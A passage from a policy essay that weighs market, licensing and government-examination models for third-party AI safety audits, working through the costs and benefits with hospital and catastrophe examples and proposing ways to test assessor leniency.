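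Tomei and colleagues repeat a projection that "AI de-risking" will be worth $276 billion by 2030. This figure comes from a 2024 model, not from sales, and it covers much more than independent assessment. If each of 12 frontier developers spent $20 million a year on audits, the total would be $240 million, less than a thousandth of the forecast. The forecast could still be right if thousands of ordinary companies buy security products and compliance software, but very little of that money would go to checking for catastrophic risk.

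### What an audit is worth

Suppose a hospital uses Developer A's AI agents to run its billing. Each year there is a 0.2% chance that an attacker hijacks the agents and costs the hospital $50 million. An audited control would cut that chance by 30%, and Developer A will adopt the control only if it has to pass the audit. The audit is then worth

0.002 × $50 million × 0.30 = $30,000

a year to the hospital. If it costs $600,000 a year, Developer A needs 20 such customers to justify the expense.

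This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, although finding enough buyers sounds easy for a company with thousands of business customers. If Developer A would have adopted the control anyway, the audit prevents no losses. It might still help the hospital choose between suppliers, but only if the hospital was seriously considering a worse one. If the result expires after six months and each new audit costs the full $600,000, the number of customers needed doubles to 40. On the other hand, a hospital that couldn't survive a $50 million loss would pay more than $30,000 to make it less likely.

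Publishing the result makes it harder to collect money for the audit, because any hospital can read a public registry for free and would rather let the other 19 pay. Developer A could buy the audit and spread the cost over all its customers' bills, at $600 each for 1,000 customers, but this brings back the problem of a company paying its own assessor.

If the hospital has insured itself against the whole loss, the insurer saves the $30,000 and could return some of it as a discount. The total saving is no larger, so counting the hospital and its insurer as separate payers would be a mistake.

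The calculation so far leaves out losses to people outside the contract. Suppose hijacked agents could also cause a catastrophe, such as a failure of power and water supplies across several countries. Suppose its yearly chance is 0.01%, it would cost outsiders $100 billion, and the same control cuts the chance by 30%. Developer A is worth $10 billion, which is the most its owners could lose.

| Who bears the loss | Yearly chance | Size of loss | Value of the control per year |
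|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 0.2% | $50 million | $30,000 |
| Developer A's owners, if courts took everything | 0.01% | $10 billion | $300,000 |
| Outsiders | 0.01% | $100 billion | $3 million |

The audit is worth five times its price to outsiders alone, so it would be a bargain for society even if Developer A had only one customer. Yet the hospital would pay no more than $30,000, because almost all of the $3 million benefit goes to people who will never sign a contract with Developer A. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change the hospital's figure. If Developer A had 19 customers and faced no liability, nobody would buy the audit.

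Liability gives owners a reason to buy the audit, but a company can't pay out more than its assets. In this example, liability would make the audit worth $300,000 to the owners, or half its price. It would be reason enough for a developer worth more than $20 billion to buy the audit, as long as its owners expected victims to sue and win. That is a lot to expect, since victims would have to prove what caused the disaster, and a court might treat an earlier clean audit as evidence that the company took care. Insurance doesn't solve this problem, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit.

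Customers will pay first for checks on the failures that would hurt them, so a market could grow very fast without any of them commissioning a test like the one on Developer A's biology safeguards.

### Market or mandate

In June 2025, Fathom proposed a government-supervised market in which governments would license private verifiers to test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, doesn't trust an unsupervised market. He told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He expects money to flow into the sector as it matures.

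Licensing private assessors keeps the flexibility of private firms and gives customers some reason to trust an assessor. A licence can make an assessor better, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to buy a test that mainly protects outsiders. A government could fix this by requiring developers to hire a licensed assessor, but most of the demand would then come from the requirement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for mandatory testing modeled on aviation. A manufacturer can't put a new type of airliner into service until a regulator has certified it, so the manufacturer pays for the tests whether or not passengers ask about them. Mandatory testing directly addresses harm to outsiders and stops a careless company from undercutting a careful one.

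Compulsory tests can still be weak. The US regulator left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI lacks aviation's record of accidents, and there is no convincing pass criterion for loss of human oversight, so a law that required developers to pass a test now could give official approval to one that meant very little. It would also favor large developers, which can afford the tests more easily than new competitors can.

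Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the government should do the examining itself, at least at first. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that no healthy verification market exists today. Its plan would cover only companies that train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Federal examiners would test those companies' models and inspect their safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent teams watching the largest banks.

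ARI distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its own safety framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. The government would always do the second job. Private verifiers could gradually take over much of the first:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each type of risk, the government and an accredited verifier chosen by the developer both examine the company.
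3. Two verifiers examine the company for each type of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The plan moves to the next phase only for risks where the regulator certifies that enough competent verifiers exist. Even then, the government would keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff could reproduce the verifiers' work and catch bad verifiers. Of the proposals, this one is the most careful about how a young market could go wrong.

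It would also require the government to hire and keep scarce experts. Officials may also be unfair or unpredictable. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. It proposes writing the criteria into law and letting courts review emergency orders, which would otherwise lapse after 72 hours. That should limit arbitrary decisions, but it can't make a reluctant administration examine anyone thoroughly.

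The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has considered how market incentives could help turn AI assurance into a profession. Accountants and engineers have recognised training, ethical codes and professional bodies that can expel them. If customers preferred qualified assessors, more people would train, and assessors with careers to protect might find it easier to resist pressure from a client. Professional standards would be useful under any of the other plans, but they are probably too weak to work alone, because Gujarat's approved pollution auditors misreported until the system for choosing and paying them changed.

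### What evidence could settle it

The argument about third parties doesn't need more data, but it is much less clear how far customers will go to protect themselves, whether licensed verifiers will stay honest, and whether government examiners would do any better.

A registry could test customer demand fairly cheaply by showing assessment results to a random half of the purchasing teams that search it, showing the rest only the suppliers' names and certificates, and recording which suppliers each team shortlists. If the results made no difference to the shortlists, Fathom's case would be much weaker. If they did, it would be worth checking whether buyers responded to tests for catastrophic misuse or only to tests concerning the buyers' own data.

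Insurers' claims records would show whether audited controls prevent losses, but large losses are so rare that this would take a long time. An insurer would need to track about 74,000 customers with the control and 74,000 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the annual loss rate from 0.2% to 0.14%, as in the hospital example. Counting smaller incidents, such as hijackings that somebody stopped in time, would work better.

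The third phase of ARI's plan would directly test whether developers choose lenient assessors. Suppose two verifiers examine the same 20 controls and disagree about six, and each time the verifier chosen by the developer passes the control while the one assigned by the government fails it. If neither verifier tended to be more lenient, all six disagreements would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Somebody would still have to repeat the disputed tests, because the assigned verifier might be too harsh. A government could run this comparison as a pilot with a few willing developers before deciding how much of the work to leave to the market.
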